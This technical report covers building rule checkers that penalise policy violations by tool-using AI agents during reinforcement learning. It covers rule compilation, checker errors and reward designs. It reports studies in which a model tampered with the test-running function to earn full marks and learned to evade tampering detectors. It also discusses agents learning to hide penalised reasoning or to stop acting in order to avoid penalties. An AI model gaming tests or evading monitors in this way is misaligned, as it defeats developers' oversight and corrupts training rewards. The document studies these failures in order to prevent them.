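2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for the clause. It can only say "block when", followed by a condition from a fixed list, and name the tools to block. Here it proposes blocking update_reservation_flights when the cabin is basic economy.
3. **Resolve.** A program checks that the proposed rule can work. The condition is on the list and the tool exists. The condition needs a reservation number, which the tool takes as an argument. No other rule makes a contradictory demand on the same tool.
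4. **Materialise.** A program writes the finished rule to a file with its source clause, and reports everything it repaired or rejected on the way.

The fixed list in the second pass keeps the model from writing rules backwards. When Yu and colleagues let the model write rules freely, some blocked exactly what the policy allowed. With the list, each condition determines whether its rule is a "forbidden" or a "precondition" type, so the model doesn't choose. This also works for clauses phrased as permissions. For example, the airline policy lists the grounds on which a customer may cancel, and the compiler turns these into a rule that blocks cancellation when none of them applies.

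The model's output varies from run to run even at its most deterministic setting, so the compiler runs the extraction five times. It keeps a combination of type, predicate and tool only if a majority of runs produced it. It counts the votes after the third pass has made its repairs.

The third pass changed little in the basic-economy rule, but it is essential for other rules. The shop policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two look-up tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. The compiler has a table of which tools can satisfy each condition, so it could exempt those two tools from the rule without calling a model. Across the airline policy, checks like this repaired or rejected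 more than a third of the model's proposals.

#### What the compiler leaves to people

A person still has to write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates each one. Three τ²-bench domains required 34 predicates and tables of the arguments each one reads and the tools that can satisfy it. The compiler then determines which predicates each clause uses and on which tools. Yu and colleagues have published the finished rules but not the compiler or the predicate code, so anyone adopting their airline rules would have to write the predicates themselves.

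The compiler also can't check whether a rule matches the meaning of its clause. The basic-economy rule passed every check but is too broad. Another part of the airline's policy lets basic-economy customers change cabin as long as they keep the same flights. Flight changes and cabin changes both go through update_reservation_flights, and the predicate checks only the current cabin, so the rule also blocks permitted upgrades. The hand-written reference rules contain the same error. If a developer used either set for penalties, the agent would learn to refuse upgrades that the airline allows. A predicate that also compared the requested flights with the booked ones would fix this.

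The model can also miss clauses. It proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop policy. Some of the skipped sections may contain nothing a program could check, but a developer should still read them, because the checker can't report a breach of a rule it doesn't have.

### Other ways to produce a checker

Several other systems put more components between the policy and the checker. This comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, who describe those systems to contrast them with their own competing system.

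FORGE uses a language model to translate the policy into Datalog, a programming language of facts and if-then rules. People then review the translation, aided by automated checks against the source clauses. VeriGuard generates code for the policy and uses a verifier to prove that the code meets a formal contract. A third approach generates guard code for each tool and rewrites it until it passes tests based on examples a language model wrote. In solver-based approaches, people and a model together translate the policy into logical constraints, and a general-purpose solver checks every call against them.

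These systems can express more than a fixed list of predicates can, and VeriGuard's proofs give a stronger guarantee than NOMOS's structural checks. But someone has to write contracts, review Datalog or maintain a solver. A proof also covers only what the contract states, so it may not reveal that a clause was misread.

Developers can skip compilation and let a language model read the conversation and judge each call. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a verifier of this type and ran it on 250 simulated airline conversations. It made 347 extra model calls, and the average conversation took 74% longer than with their rule-based blocker. Agents succeeded about as often with either one. Training may need verdicts on many thousands of attempts, so using the rule-based checker there would save time and model calls. It also always gives the same count to two attempts with identical events.

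#### Rules from tool categories

Li and Shi tried a way of producing rules that takes much less work. They labelled each tool as observe, mutate, verify or terminal. A tool that reads a file observes, one that overwrites it mutates, one that runs tests verifies, and one that submits the finished work is terminal. From these labels and the error codes that the tools return, they derived three general rules to replace all their hand-written ones. Such a rule might require the agent to observe something before mutating it, whether it is a file, an order or a booking.

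On a four-stage chain of file operations, an agent trained with the three general rules learned almost as efficiently as one trained with the hand-written set. But file tools suit this approach unusually well because they have clear categories and informative error codes. General rules also omit company policies that can't be inferred from tool labels, such as special treatment of basic-economy bookings or separate approval for each refund. Generic ordering rules led to the collapse on the airline-style tasks. Tool categories are a reasonable starting point for rules about order and repetition, provided someone checks the resulting rules against the actual policy.

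### Why the checker should read actions and not reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The loop above skips this text, so it may miss useful information. For example, an agent might write "asking could make the customer leave, so I'll just issue the refund". A checker that read this could record why the agent broke R2 as well as the violation itself.

An agent breaks a rule through its actions, not its reasoning, and only its actions affect the customer. It may consider skipping the confirmation and then ask anyway, or plan to ask and then forget. A program can also compare a tool call's name, arguments and result with a rule, whereas free text needs another model to interpret it. Li and Shi warn against using a learned judge of compliance to reward an agent, because the agent can learn to fool the judge.

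Penalising a model's reasoning can also teach it to hide that reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Developers would lose a useful way to find out why an agent broke a rule, and perhaps to notice misbehaviour that no rule covers. They can still read the reasoning to investigate problems, as long as they don't use their findings to set the reward.

A checker that never reads the reasoning can still affect it, because a penalty on the whole attempt also applies to the reasoning that led to the forbidden call. Li and Shi penalise only the offending call, which puts less direct pressure on the reasoning.

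## Testing the checker before it becomes a reward

A rule checker can raise a false alarm by flagging a call that broke no rule, or it can miss a real violation. A developer who only wants to measure an agent can tolerate some error. Yu and colleagues compared agents with and without a runtime blocker, scoring both under a strict and a looser reading of the rules. The two readings gave very different violation rates, but the blocker lowered the rate under each.

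During training, the checker's errors affect what the agent learns. Suppose that, in the earlier example of four refund attempts with λ = 0.5, the checker flags attempt A, which asked the customer, and misses attempt B, which didn't. A's reward falls to 0.5 and B's rises to 1, so their advantages swap, with B now getting +1.18 and A +0.51. The update then reinforces the unconfirmed refund more than twice as strongly as the confirmed one, and this happens in every batch where the checker repeats the mistake.

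If the errors are random, a penalty can tolerate quite a lot of them. Suppose the checker catches a violation with probability $p$ and wrongly flags a clean attempt with probability $f$. Breaking the rule once then costs $\lambda(p - f)$ more, on average, than keeping it. If breaking the rule raises the chance of success by $g$, the penalty outweighs the gain only when

$$\lambda(p - f) > g$$

In the earlier invented example, attempts that skipped the confirmation succeeded 80% of the time and attempts that asked succeeded 60%, so $g$ = 0.2. With λ = 0.5, a checker that is right 90% of the time ($p$ = 0.9, $f$ = 0.1) lowers the average reward for skipping by 0.4 relative to asking, which outweighs the gain. A checker that is right 70% of the time lowers it by 0.2, which only cancels the gain.

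This calculation treats $p$ as fixed. If the checker always misses one kind of violation, the agent can switch to that kind, for which $p$ is zero.

### Penalties from imperfect detectors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested both kinds of error. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where the model's code could replace the function that ran the tests. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, so tampering with that function could earn full marks without solving the problem. They penalised responses that a detector flagged as tampering, and ran each version with ten different random seeds.

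Wong and colleagues simulated some of the detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random, making them 90%, 70% or 50% accurate. The realistic detectors were a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

With the realistic detectors, most runs still ended in tampering, and the trained models solved about as many problems as the untrained one. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well or better, even though the realistic ones had been at least as accurate before training. Wong and colleagues estimate that with the 90% detector, tampering earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. The realistic detectors' errors followed patterns, and the model learned to respond in ways that made those errors more common. *hacktrace* (2026), which also studies penalties for reward hacking in code,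 calls this a feedback loop because training against a detector changes the behaviour it has to detect.

These models wrote single responses rather than chains of tool calls, and the realistic detectors were learned models. A rule checker that reads only calls, tool results and the customer's messages is harder to exploit, because the agent can't change the result by describing its actions differently. But a rule checker makes the same error whenever the same conditions recur. If customer_confirmed accepts any "yes" from the customer, an agent that asks "Shall I look into this for you?" will get a yes, and the checker will count it as approval of a refund every time.

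Wong and colleagues had more success with a probe trained on the tampering itself, using responses from three earlier runs without a penalty. The probe suppressed tampering when they repeated those runs and when they used new seeds, although with new seeds the model still learned to evade it to some extent. A developer could test a rule checker in a similar way by training the agent briefly on the outcome alone, collecting the violations it discovers, and checking whether the rule checker catches them.

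### Using a language model as the checker

A language model might catch violations that a fixed rule misses. Li and Shi tested this on customer-service tasks, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and three seeds. The same model served as agent and critic, so that no judgements came from a larger model. At first the agent failed nearly every attempt, so the outcome gave almost no signal and the agent had to learn from the penalty.

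| Source of the penalty | Precision | Recall | Violations per attempt | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic that changes with the agent | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Frozen critic | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real violations that get flagged. The rule scores perfectly on both because Li and Shi used it as the standard.

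The critic scored very well in testing but had no useful effect as a penalty. The frozen version failed in the same way, so the critic's changes during training can't be the cause. Li and Shi blame its false alarms and give a false-positive rate of about 6%. But a precision of 0.94 means that 6% of the critic's flags were wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of clean calls that it flagged, which could be much higher or lower depending on how many clean calls there were.

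Random false alarms at this level also seem unlikely to explain the whole failure, since Wong and colleagues' simulated detector worked with 10% of its labels flipped. The tasks and rewards were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The critic's false alarms may have fallen on the calls the agent most needed to make. Li and Shi could have tested their explanation by adding random errors to the rule's verdicts, but they don't report doing so.

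The rule's advantage is also less certain than the averages make it look. Three seeds would produce a success rate of 0.33 ± 0.47 if one solved every task and the other two solved none. If ± 0.44 is the spread across seeds, one seed must have averaged roughly 0.9 to 1.0 violations per attempt, about as many as with the critic. This is hard to reconcile with Li and Shi's description of the rule as decisive on every seed. The experiment is a reason to prefer a rule where one is available, but three seeds are too few to say how much better it is.

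Li and Shi also tested the critic on the airline tasks by having it predict which attempts would fail despite breaking no rule. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the semantic rules. But when they used the same critic as a training reward, the agent's success fell from 0.01 to zero. A model that helps people find transcripts worth reading can therefore be a bad source of penalties.

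The critic had a more basic weakness with rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as a rule that the agent must read a file before overwriting it. It missed nearly all violations of these rules, even when Li and Shi gave it the rules, and larger critics did no better. A program with a fact store can check such rules easily.

### Rules that cannot work as written

A developer can find some faults in a checker without running an agent at all. Yu and colleagues' compiler checks each proposed rule against the available tools, and the same checks work on hand-written rules and take milliseconds. They found these faults in 79 proposed rules for the airline and 53 for the shop:

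| Fault | Example | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | "Authenticate the customer first" also blocks the look-ups that authenticate customers | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read-only tools | The agent needs the customer's approval to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument the tool lacks | An insurance rule guards the tool for changing flights, which doesn't take the argument the rule reads | 8 | 1 |
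| Nothing can satisfy the condition | The customer must be authenticated, but the airline has no authentication tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | A rule about eligibility for compensation names no tool | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

These totals count the same mistake more than once, because the compiler extracts rules from the policy five times. Yu and colleagues also switched off every check on a separate set of proposals, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules in the finished checker could not function. With a stronger language model, six of the 91 airline proposals still read an argument the tool lacked, and one finished rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools.

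A rule that nothing can satisfy is easy to notice when the checker blocks violations, because the agent stops immediately. It is harder to spot when the checker only penalises them, because the calls still go through and the agent can still succeed. The checker subtracts λ for each guarded call. If every attempt in a group makes the same number of these calls, the penalties cancel out under GRPO. Otherwise, attempts with fewer calls score better and the agent learns to avoid the tool.

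A missing argument can have the opposite effect. In the AgentDojo version of the checker, a forbidden rule whose argument is missing never fires, so the agent always appears to obey it. Yu and colleagues' compiler repairs such rules by substituting a broader predicate. In the simulated chat system, this reduced the injected attacks that went through from 15 of 105 to none, but it also cut the agent's success on attack-free tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. Those figures come from a blocker, but a penalty based on the repaired rule would probably punish a lot of legitimate work too.

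The checks also test only one rule at a time. Two rules can both pass even if each blocks the tool the other needs, which leaves the agent unable to satisfy either. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own predicates, and it passed the checks.

### Replaying the checker over recorded runs

A rule can pass all of these checks and still forbid the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues' compiler turned a telecoms policy clause, "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed because the tool existed, the arguments matched, and the agent could satisfy the condition.

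Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying the rule over recorded runs of an agent that had worked without a blocker. For each rule and each tool it guards, they calculated

$$\text{flag rate} = \frac{\text{flagged calls to the tool in successful runs}}{\text{all calls to the tool in successful runs}}$$

The rule flagged 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. About half of all successful runs contained a payment request, so penalising them would have discouraged a step that many tasks needed. The same rule applied to the tool for restoring a customer's phone line, where it flagged none of 44 calls. The developer should therefore remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the phone line tool.

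Yu and colleagues treat a flag rate of 90% or more as a sign that a rule is wrong. No airline or shop rule reached that rate, but some came close. The confirmation rule flagged 5 of the 6 bookings in successful airline runs, and the rules on flight changes flagged 31 of 43 calls. Most of these flags came from reading the confirmation requirement strictly.

The 90% line suits a blocker better than a penalty, because a blocked agent can ask the customer again and carry on, while a penalised agent can't redo the call and just receives a lower reward. With the blocker, the airline agent's success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that increase alone was not statistically significant. Before training, someone should read the flagged calls and decide whether the company wants to discourage them.

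Yu recommends a stricter test for a checker used in training: in successful runs, it should flag no change that the user asked for. His own AgentDojo checker fails this test, since 26 of the 71 successful runs it flagged were false alarms, but he trained with it unchanged. In the simulated office, for example, one rule flagged actions on people or files that the user had not named, although three of the training tasks required such actions.

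After training on this checker, the agent also almost stopped making payments. In one task in the simulated bank, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the checker flagged the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. This task supplied the only successful payments in the training data, so rejecting them left no example of a permitted payment. That is probably part of the reason the agent almost stopped paying.

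The bank example also involves a conflict between the policy and the task. Under the written policy, the agent should show the user an account number found only in a document, rather than send money to that account. The checker applied the policy correctly, but the benchmark gave credit for breaking it. Rewriting the predicate would not resolve this conflict, so a developer has to decide whether the policy or the task is right.

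### What replay cannot show

Replay tests only the calls that an agent made in the recordings. The airline's confirmation rule also applies to the tool for sending compensation certificates, but no successful run in Yu and colleagues' recordings used that tool, so the replay didn't test the rule there. The recordings continue as if the checker had not intervened, whereas a trained agent will act differently and may make calls that appear in no recording. A successful run can also contain a forbidden call, so a flag in a successful run isn't always a false alarm.

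Reading the flagged calls can't reveal misses either, so someone has to look at calls the checker passed. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 160 flagged and unflagged calls against the same policy clauses. The model disagreed with the checker on 77. After rereading the transcripts, they attributed 30 disagreements to the model's errors and 43 to differences of interpretation. Three were real misses by the checker, and one remained unresolved. The model was useful for finding calls to examine, but its verdicts were too unreliable to replace the checker's.

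All three misses came from the shop. In one, the agent sent a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card. In the other two, it exchanged an item for the same item. After Yu and colleagues added rules for both cases, the shop's measured violation rate rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without the blocker and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. The blocker had no rule for either case, so it had not blocked these calls. An agent trained on a checker with the same gaps would not have been penalised for these violations.

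Comparing two sets of rules can miss mistakes that both share, and people who write tests from the same reading of a policy tend to repeat its mistakes. Yu and colleagues' hand-written airline rules matched all 228 refusals that their compiled rules produced on recorded calls. At least four of those refusals were wrong, because both sets banned cabin upgrades that basic-economy customers were allowed.

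### Rules that pass because nothing happened

A checker's verdict can also be correct but uninformative when the rule has nothing to apply to. Logicians call such a rule vacuously satisfied. For example, a refusal passes Elkoussy and Perez's rule that everything an answer names must appear in the tool outputs, because a refusal names nothing.

The rule passed 20.9% of the answers in their experiment, but a language-model judge that read the whole record found only 6.4% fully supported. Refusals may not explain the whole gap, since an answer can use names from the tool outputs and still make a false claim about them. But when Elkoussy and Perez told the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, to answer only from evidence or refuse, its pass rate rose from 0% to 3.7%, and correct answers accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of that increase. They did not study how such errors affect training when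 the rule is part of the reward.

The refund shop's rules have the same property, because an agent that never issues a refund breaks none of them. A report of "no violations in 100 runs" could describe 100 properly confirmed refunds or 100 conversations in which the agent did nothing. The checker can distinguish these cases by returning one of three verdicts for each rule: kept, broken or not tested. A rule is "not tested" if the agent never made a call that the rule applies to. The developer can then calculate compliance from the kept and broken cases alone, and report the untested ones separately.

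This changes the measurement but not the penalty, since $v$ is zero whether the agent kept a rule or never faced a situation that tested it. The outcome reward therefore has to distinguish the two cases. If the success check also accepts doing nothing, as it does for some airline tasks, the agent can earn the full reward without showing that it follows the rule.

### A checklist for release

None of these experiments establishes an error rate at which a checker becomes safe to train on, so the thresholds below are judgements. A developer should tighten them for rules whose violation has serious consequences.

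1. Run the structural checks on every rule, and accept no faults. Then run the whole set over one known-good trajectory for each kind of task. Each should come back with $v$ = 0, which helps catch rules that block each other.
2. Write short test trajectories for each rule. Include one that keeps it, one that breaks it, one with the right calls in the wrong order, one with a missing fact and one with no guarded call. All the verdicts should be correct, and the last should be "not tested".
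3. Replay the checker over at least 100 successful runs that contain guarded calls, drawn from as many different tasks as possible. Calculate the flag rate separately for each rule and tool, and treat 90% or more as a sign that the rule is wrong. Below that, read the flagged calls, and don't release the rule while it flags anything that the user requested and the policy allows.
4. Read 100 unflagged calls for each rule. If any of them is a violation, find out which other calls the same gap would let through and fix it, however rare it looks. Even with no misses in 100 independent calls, the true miss rate could be about 3%.
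5. Leave a rule out of the reward for any tool with fewer than 20 permitted uses in the successful runs. Use a blocker there until more examples are available.
6. Estimate $g$ by comparing the success rates of attempts that break the rule and attempts that keep it. Check that $\lambda(p - f)$ is at least twice as large, since the estimates will be rough and the agent may find violations that the checker catches less often.
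7. Repeat the third and fourth steps on fresh attempts during training, for example every 50 updates. Pause if a new kind of miss appears, or if violations fall because the agent has stopped making the guarded calls.

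## Combining the outcome and the violations in one reward

After the success check and the rule checker have run, each attempt has a verified outcome $u$ and a violation count $v$, which the developer has to combine into one reward. The formula determines whether a success that broke a rule gets a higher reward than a failure that broke none, and whether violations lower the reward when the task fails.

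### Four designs

| Design | Reward |
|---|---|
| Additive | $u - \lambda v$ |
| Gated with a floor | $u \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - \lambda v)$ |
| Strict | 1 if $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Weighted sum | $w_1 \cdot$ compliance $+\ w_2 \cdot$ answer $+\ w_3 \cdot$ closeness to a reference run |

The additive design is the formula from the start of the report. In the gated design, a form of outcome gating, an attempt earns credit only if it achieves the task. Violations reduce that credit, but a floor stops it from going below zero. The strict design rewards only a clean success, meaning an attempt that achieves the task with no violation. Yu gives the additive formula but accepts an attempt as a good example only if $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, so he never has to choose λ.

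Here are the first three designs applied to the four refund attempts. In A, the agent asked and refunded correctly. In B, it refunded correctly without asking. In C, it asked but never refunded, and in D, it made two unauthorised refunds.

| Attempt | $u$ | $v$ | Additive, λ = 0.3 | Additive, λ = 1.2 | Gated, λ = 0.3 | Gated, λ = 1.2 | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
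| B | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | −2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The additive design gives all four attempts different rewards. At λ = 0.3, B scores higher than C, so a correct refund without permission is better than no refund. At λ = 1.2, the order reverses. For a single violation, the switch happens at λ = 1, and a developer should choose deliberately whether to set λ above or below that. Ranking a success with a violation above a failure without one seems right when the violation is editing a file the agent hadn't read, but most companies would prefer the failure to a bank transfer the customer never approved.

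The gated design gives C and D the same reward because both failed. Its floor can also give successes with different numbers of violations the same reward. At λ = 0.3, the reward reaches zero at the fourth violation, so a success with 4 violations scores the same as one with 40. When λ is 1 or more, the gated and strict designs are identical.

The strict design only separates A from everything else, so after one violation, neither finishing the task nor breaking more rules changes the agent's reward.

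### A weighted sum of partial scores

Elkoussy and Perez train with the fourth design. Half the weight goes to their compliance score, the weighted share of constraints that the agent kept. A quarter goes to the answer, which earns 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong but properly formatted. The last quarter measures how close the agent's tool calls are to a reference run:

$$R_{\text{dist}} = e^{-d}$$

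Here $d$ is the number of edits needed to turn one list of calls into the other. Adding, removing or replacing a call counts as 1 edit, and changing only its arguments counts as 0.5.

Suppose the reference run for the refund is one look-up and one refund of the right amount, and a failed refund counts as a well-formatted wrong answer. With the example compliance scores given earlier (1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4), the rewards come out like this:

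| Attempt | Compliance × 0.5 | Answer × 0.25 | Closeness × 0.25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

D, which paid out twice without permission, earns more than C. B loses only 0.15 for skipping the confirmation, while an otherwise correct agent that looked up the order twice would lose 0.16, because the extra call departs from the reference. The reward also doesn't require success, so an agent that copies the reference calls exactly, keeps every constraint and then reports the wrong answer still earns 0.775.

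These properties make the reward a poor fit for a refund agent, but they matter less in the setting it was made for. Elkoussy and Perez's tasks are fixed procedures on integers, where the correct answer follows from making the right calls in the right order. After they trained Qwen3-4B on 300 such examples, its accuracy on held-out patterns rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. A customer-service task usually has several acceptable routes, and a reward based on one reference run would penalise some of them.

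*CoVe* (2026), a system for generating and checking training conversations for tool-using agents, also rewards partial success. The reward is its verifier's score, which depends on how many of the task's constraints an attempt satisfies and whether it makes redundant calls. Like a reward for closeness to a reference, this reward penalises wasted calls as well as forbidden ones.

### The range for λ

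In the additive design, the penalty weight λ has to be large enough that breaking a rule doesn't raise the expected reward, but small enough that acting still has a higher expected reward than doing nothing. Both limits follow from arithmetic on the reward formula, not from experiments.

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p_c$ if it keeps a rule and $p_v$ if it breaks it $k$ times. As before, the penalty, here $\lambda k$, has to outweigh the gain in success. With an accurate checker, compliance therefore pays only when

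$$\lambda > \frac{p_v - p_c}{k}$$

Now suppose the agent's current behaviour succeeds with probability $p$ and commits $q$ violations per attempt on average. (Here $p$ is a success rate, not the checker's chance of catching a violation, as it was earlier.) Its average reward is $p - \lambda q$. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules and, on most tasks, fails, so it earns 0. Doing nothing therefore pays more once

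$$\lambda > \frac{p}{q}$$

A usable λ must lie between these two limits, and sometimes no such value exists. For example, an agent early in training might face a mixture of easy and hard tasks. On the easy tasks, it succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks a rule once and 70% of the time if it follows the rule. On the hard tasks, it succeeds 5% of the time and commits two violations per attempt.

- On the easy tasks, compliance pays only if λ > (0.9 − 0.7)/1 = 0.2.
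- On the hard tasks, acting pays only if λ < 0.05/2 = 0.025.

No single penalty weight λ both deters violations on easy tasks and makes hard tasks worth attempting, and an intermediate value can fail at both. At λ = 0.1, breaking the rule on easy tasks earns a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for keeping it, while acting on hard tasks earns −0.15, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

The conflict can go away as the agent improves. If it later succeeds on 60% of the hard tasks with one violation per attempt, the upper limit on λ rises to 0.6, and any λ between 0.2 and 0.6 works.

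The upper limit on λ compares doing nothing with what the agent does now, not with the best it could do. An agent that sometimes achieves the hard tasks without breaking a rule earns more than 0 at any λ, so inaction isn't the best policy even when the penalty is large. But a large penalty makes inaction the nearest improvement on the agent's current behaviour, and training can settle there before the agent has found a way to succeed without breaking a rule.

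#### What the limit looks like on real tasks

Li and Shi's outcome-only agent had a 12% success rate on TerminalBench and committed 3.71 violations per attempt, so the upper limit is 0.03.

For Yu and colleagues' untrained airline agent, with 39.2% success and 0.94 violating calls per run, the limit is higher, at 0.42. But an agent can pass some airline tasks by changing nothing, as one of Yu's trained models did in 31.7% of its runs. If doing nothing succeeds with probability $p_0$, the limit is $(p - p_0)/q$, which here is about 0.08. This figure is rough because the two success rates come from different models and slightly different selections of runs, but it shows that a success check that accepts inaction can narrow the range considerably.

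#### Why a small λ may not help

GRPO complicates this arithmetic because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts at a task. When every attempt in a group fails, the additive reward is just $-\lambda v$, so the division cancels λ and a penalty of 0.001 produces practically the same update as a penalty of 10. With a 5% success rate and eight attempts per task, about two thirds of groups contain no successes. On these hard tasks, lowering λ below 0.025 would leave most of the pressure to avoid violations at full strength.

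This is also where the additive design is most useful. Li and Shi explain both effects through the variance of the reward within a group. For $r = u - \lambda v$, their formula becomes

$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}(u) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(v) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(u, v)$$

When every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, so the algorithm can learn only from differences in violations between attempts. This is useful if the agent learns to do less damage while it is still learning to succeed, but harmful if it learns to stop trying.

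The last term can cause trouble when breaking a rule helps. Suppose every attempt in a group that breaks the rule once succeeds, and every attempt that follows it fails. Then $u = v$ throughout. At λ = 1 the penalty cancels the outcome reward, so every reward is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

### What outcome gating avoids and what it gives up

The gated reward never goes below zero, so doing nothing can't beat acting. It still favours compliance when λ is large enough. With the same symbols, breaking the rule earns $p_v \max(0, 1 - \lambda k)$, and compliance pays when

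$$\lambda > \frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{p_c}{p_v}\right)$$

For the easy tasks above, this means λ must exceed 0.22, and no upper limit conflicts with that. At λ = 0.3, the agent earns 0.63 by breaking the rule and 0.7 by keeping it. On the hard tasks the agent earns little, but trying never leaves it worse off than not trying.

However, the gated reward does not penalise violations in failed attempts. On the hard tasks, 95% of attempts fail, with about two violations each. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are identical and the group produces no update. The design also removes the incentive to be careful once a task is going badly. For example, if the customer has left and the refund can no longer succeed, the agent can break any rule without penalty.

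The strict design has the same weakness and gives the model less to learn from. If clean successes make up 5% of attempts, two thirds of groups of eight contain none. The design becomes more practical once clean successes are common. Of Yu and colleagues' 250 airline runs, 81 (32%) were clean successes on the strict reading of confirmation. If all tasks were equally hard, fewer than one group in twenty would contain no clean successes at that rate.

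A developer could start with the gated reward and switch to the additive one once the agent's success rate allows a λ between the two limits. This follows from the arithmetic but is not a tested method. Where a failed attempt can do serious damage even in training, the developer can use a runtime blocker during the early period.

#### Evidence from driving

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared a multiplied reward with several alternatives. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The benchmark's score multiplies pass-or-fail checks, such as staying on the drivable road and causing no collision, by an average of softer measures, such as progress and comfort. Failing any check reduces the score to zero, much as one violation does in the strict design.

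| Training reward | Score on real driving scenes |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.651 |
| The benchmark's multiplied score | 0.612 |
| Weighted sum, equal fixed weights | 0.490 |
| Weighted sum, fixed weights chosen from the starting model's behaviour | 0.623 |
| Weighted sum, weights adjusted during training | 0.774 |

Training on the multiplied score made the model worse on that score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the signal lost whenever a check fails. But both sums with fixed weights also ended below the starting model, and the one with equal weights did much worse than the multiplied score. So the experiment is weak evidence against gating as such. Only the version that adjusted its weights during training worked.

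### Letting training adjust λ

A developer may find it hard to say what one unconfirmed refund is worth as a fraction of a success, but easier to say how many are tolerable. Constrained optimisation starts from that number:

$$\text{maximise } E[u] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[v] \le d$$

Here $E$ means the average over attempts, and $d$ is the number of violations per attempt that the developer will accept. With $d = 0.05$, the agent should succeed as often as possible while averaging at most one violation in 20 attempts.

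The idea comes from constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts, sees a new state and collects rewards. The constrained kind adds one or more costs, each with an upper limit on its expected total. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the usual way to solve it, which is to combine the objective and the limit in one expression called the Lagrangian:

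$$\max_{\text{agent}}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ E[u] - \lambda\,(E[v] - d)$$

For a fixed λ, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant that the agent can't affect, so the agent trains on the additive reward $u - \lambda v$. The difference is that λ now moves. After each batch, the program updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{v} - d)\big)$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average number of violations per attempt in the batch, and η (eta) is a small step size. The penalty per violation rises when $\bar{v}$ is above the limit and falls when it is below, so that training can focus more on the task.

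The two alternating steps converge on a solution under suitable conditions, but the theory showing this covers idealised problems, not a language model trained on a few hundred batches.

Before language-model agents existed, *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) turned rules about whole trajectories, written in a formal language, into costs of this kind and tested them in simulated robotics and Atari games. A rule checker that supplies $v$ does the same for rules about tool calls.

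#### Constrained training of language models

In the driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues set a 1% failure limit for three checks and let the program set their weights. The main reward covered progress and comfort. This raised the share of scenes in which the car stayed on the drivable road from 79% to 93%, while progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796. The car still exceeded the 1% limit on the test scenes, leaving the drivable road in 7% of them and causing a collision in 4%.

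They also found that GRPO can interfere with λ. If the program adds up the reward and the penalties before dividing by the group's standard deviation, changing one weight also changes the influence of all the others. Standardising each part separately before combining them raised the driving score from 0.743 to 0.774.

The objective and the constraint can also be swapped. On grade-school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 88.7% of the problems right, while a rival multi-reward method produced much shorter answers but got 76.8% right. For the refund shop, the equivalent would be to minimise violations while requiring a set success rate, so that an agent that did nothing would fail the constraint.

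In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an agent that searches for documents, reads them and answers questions. They set a limit of 0.08 on the average cost of unsupported claims in final answers and a limit of 0.01 on attempts to access fields reserved for the evaluator. Each limit had its own λ, which started at 0, was updated with a step size of 0.05 and could not exceed 10.

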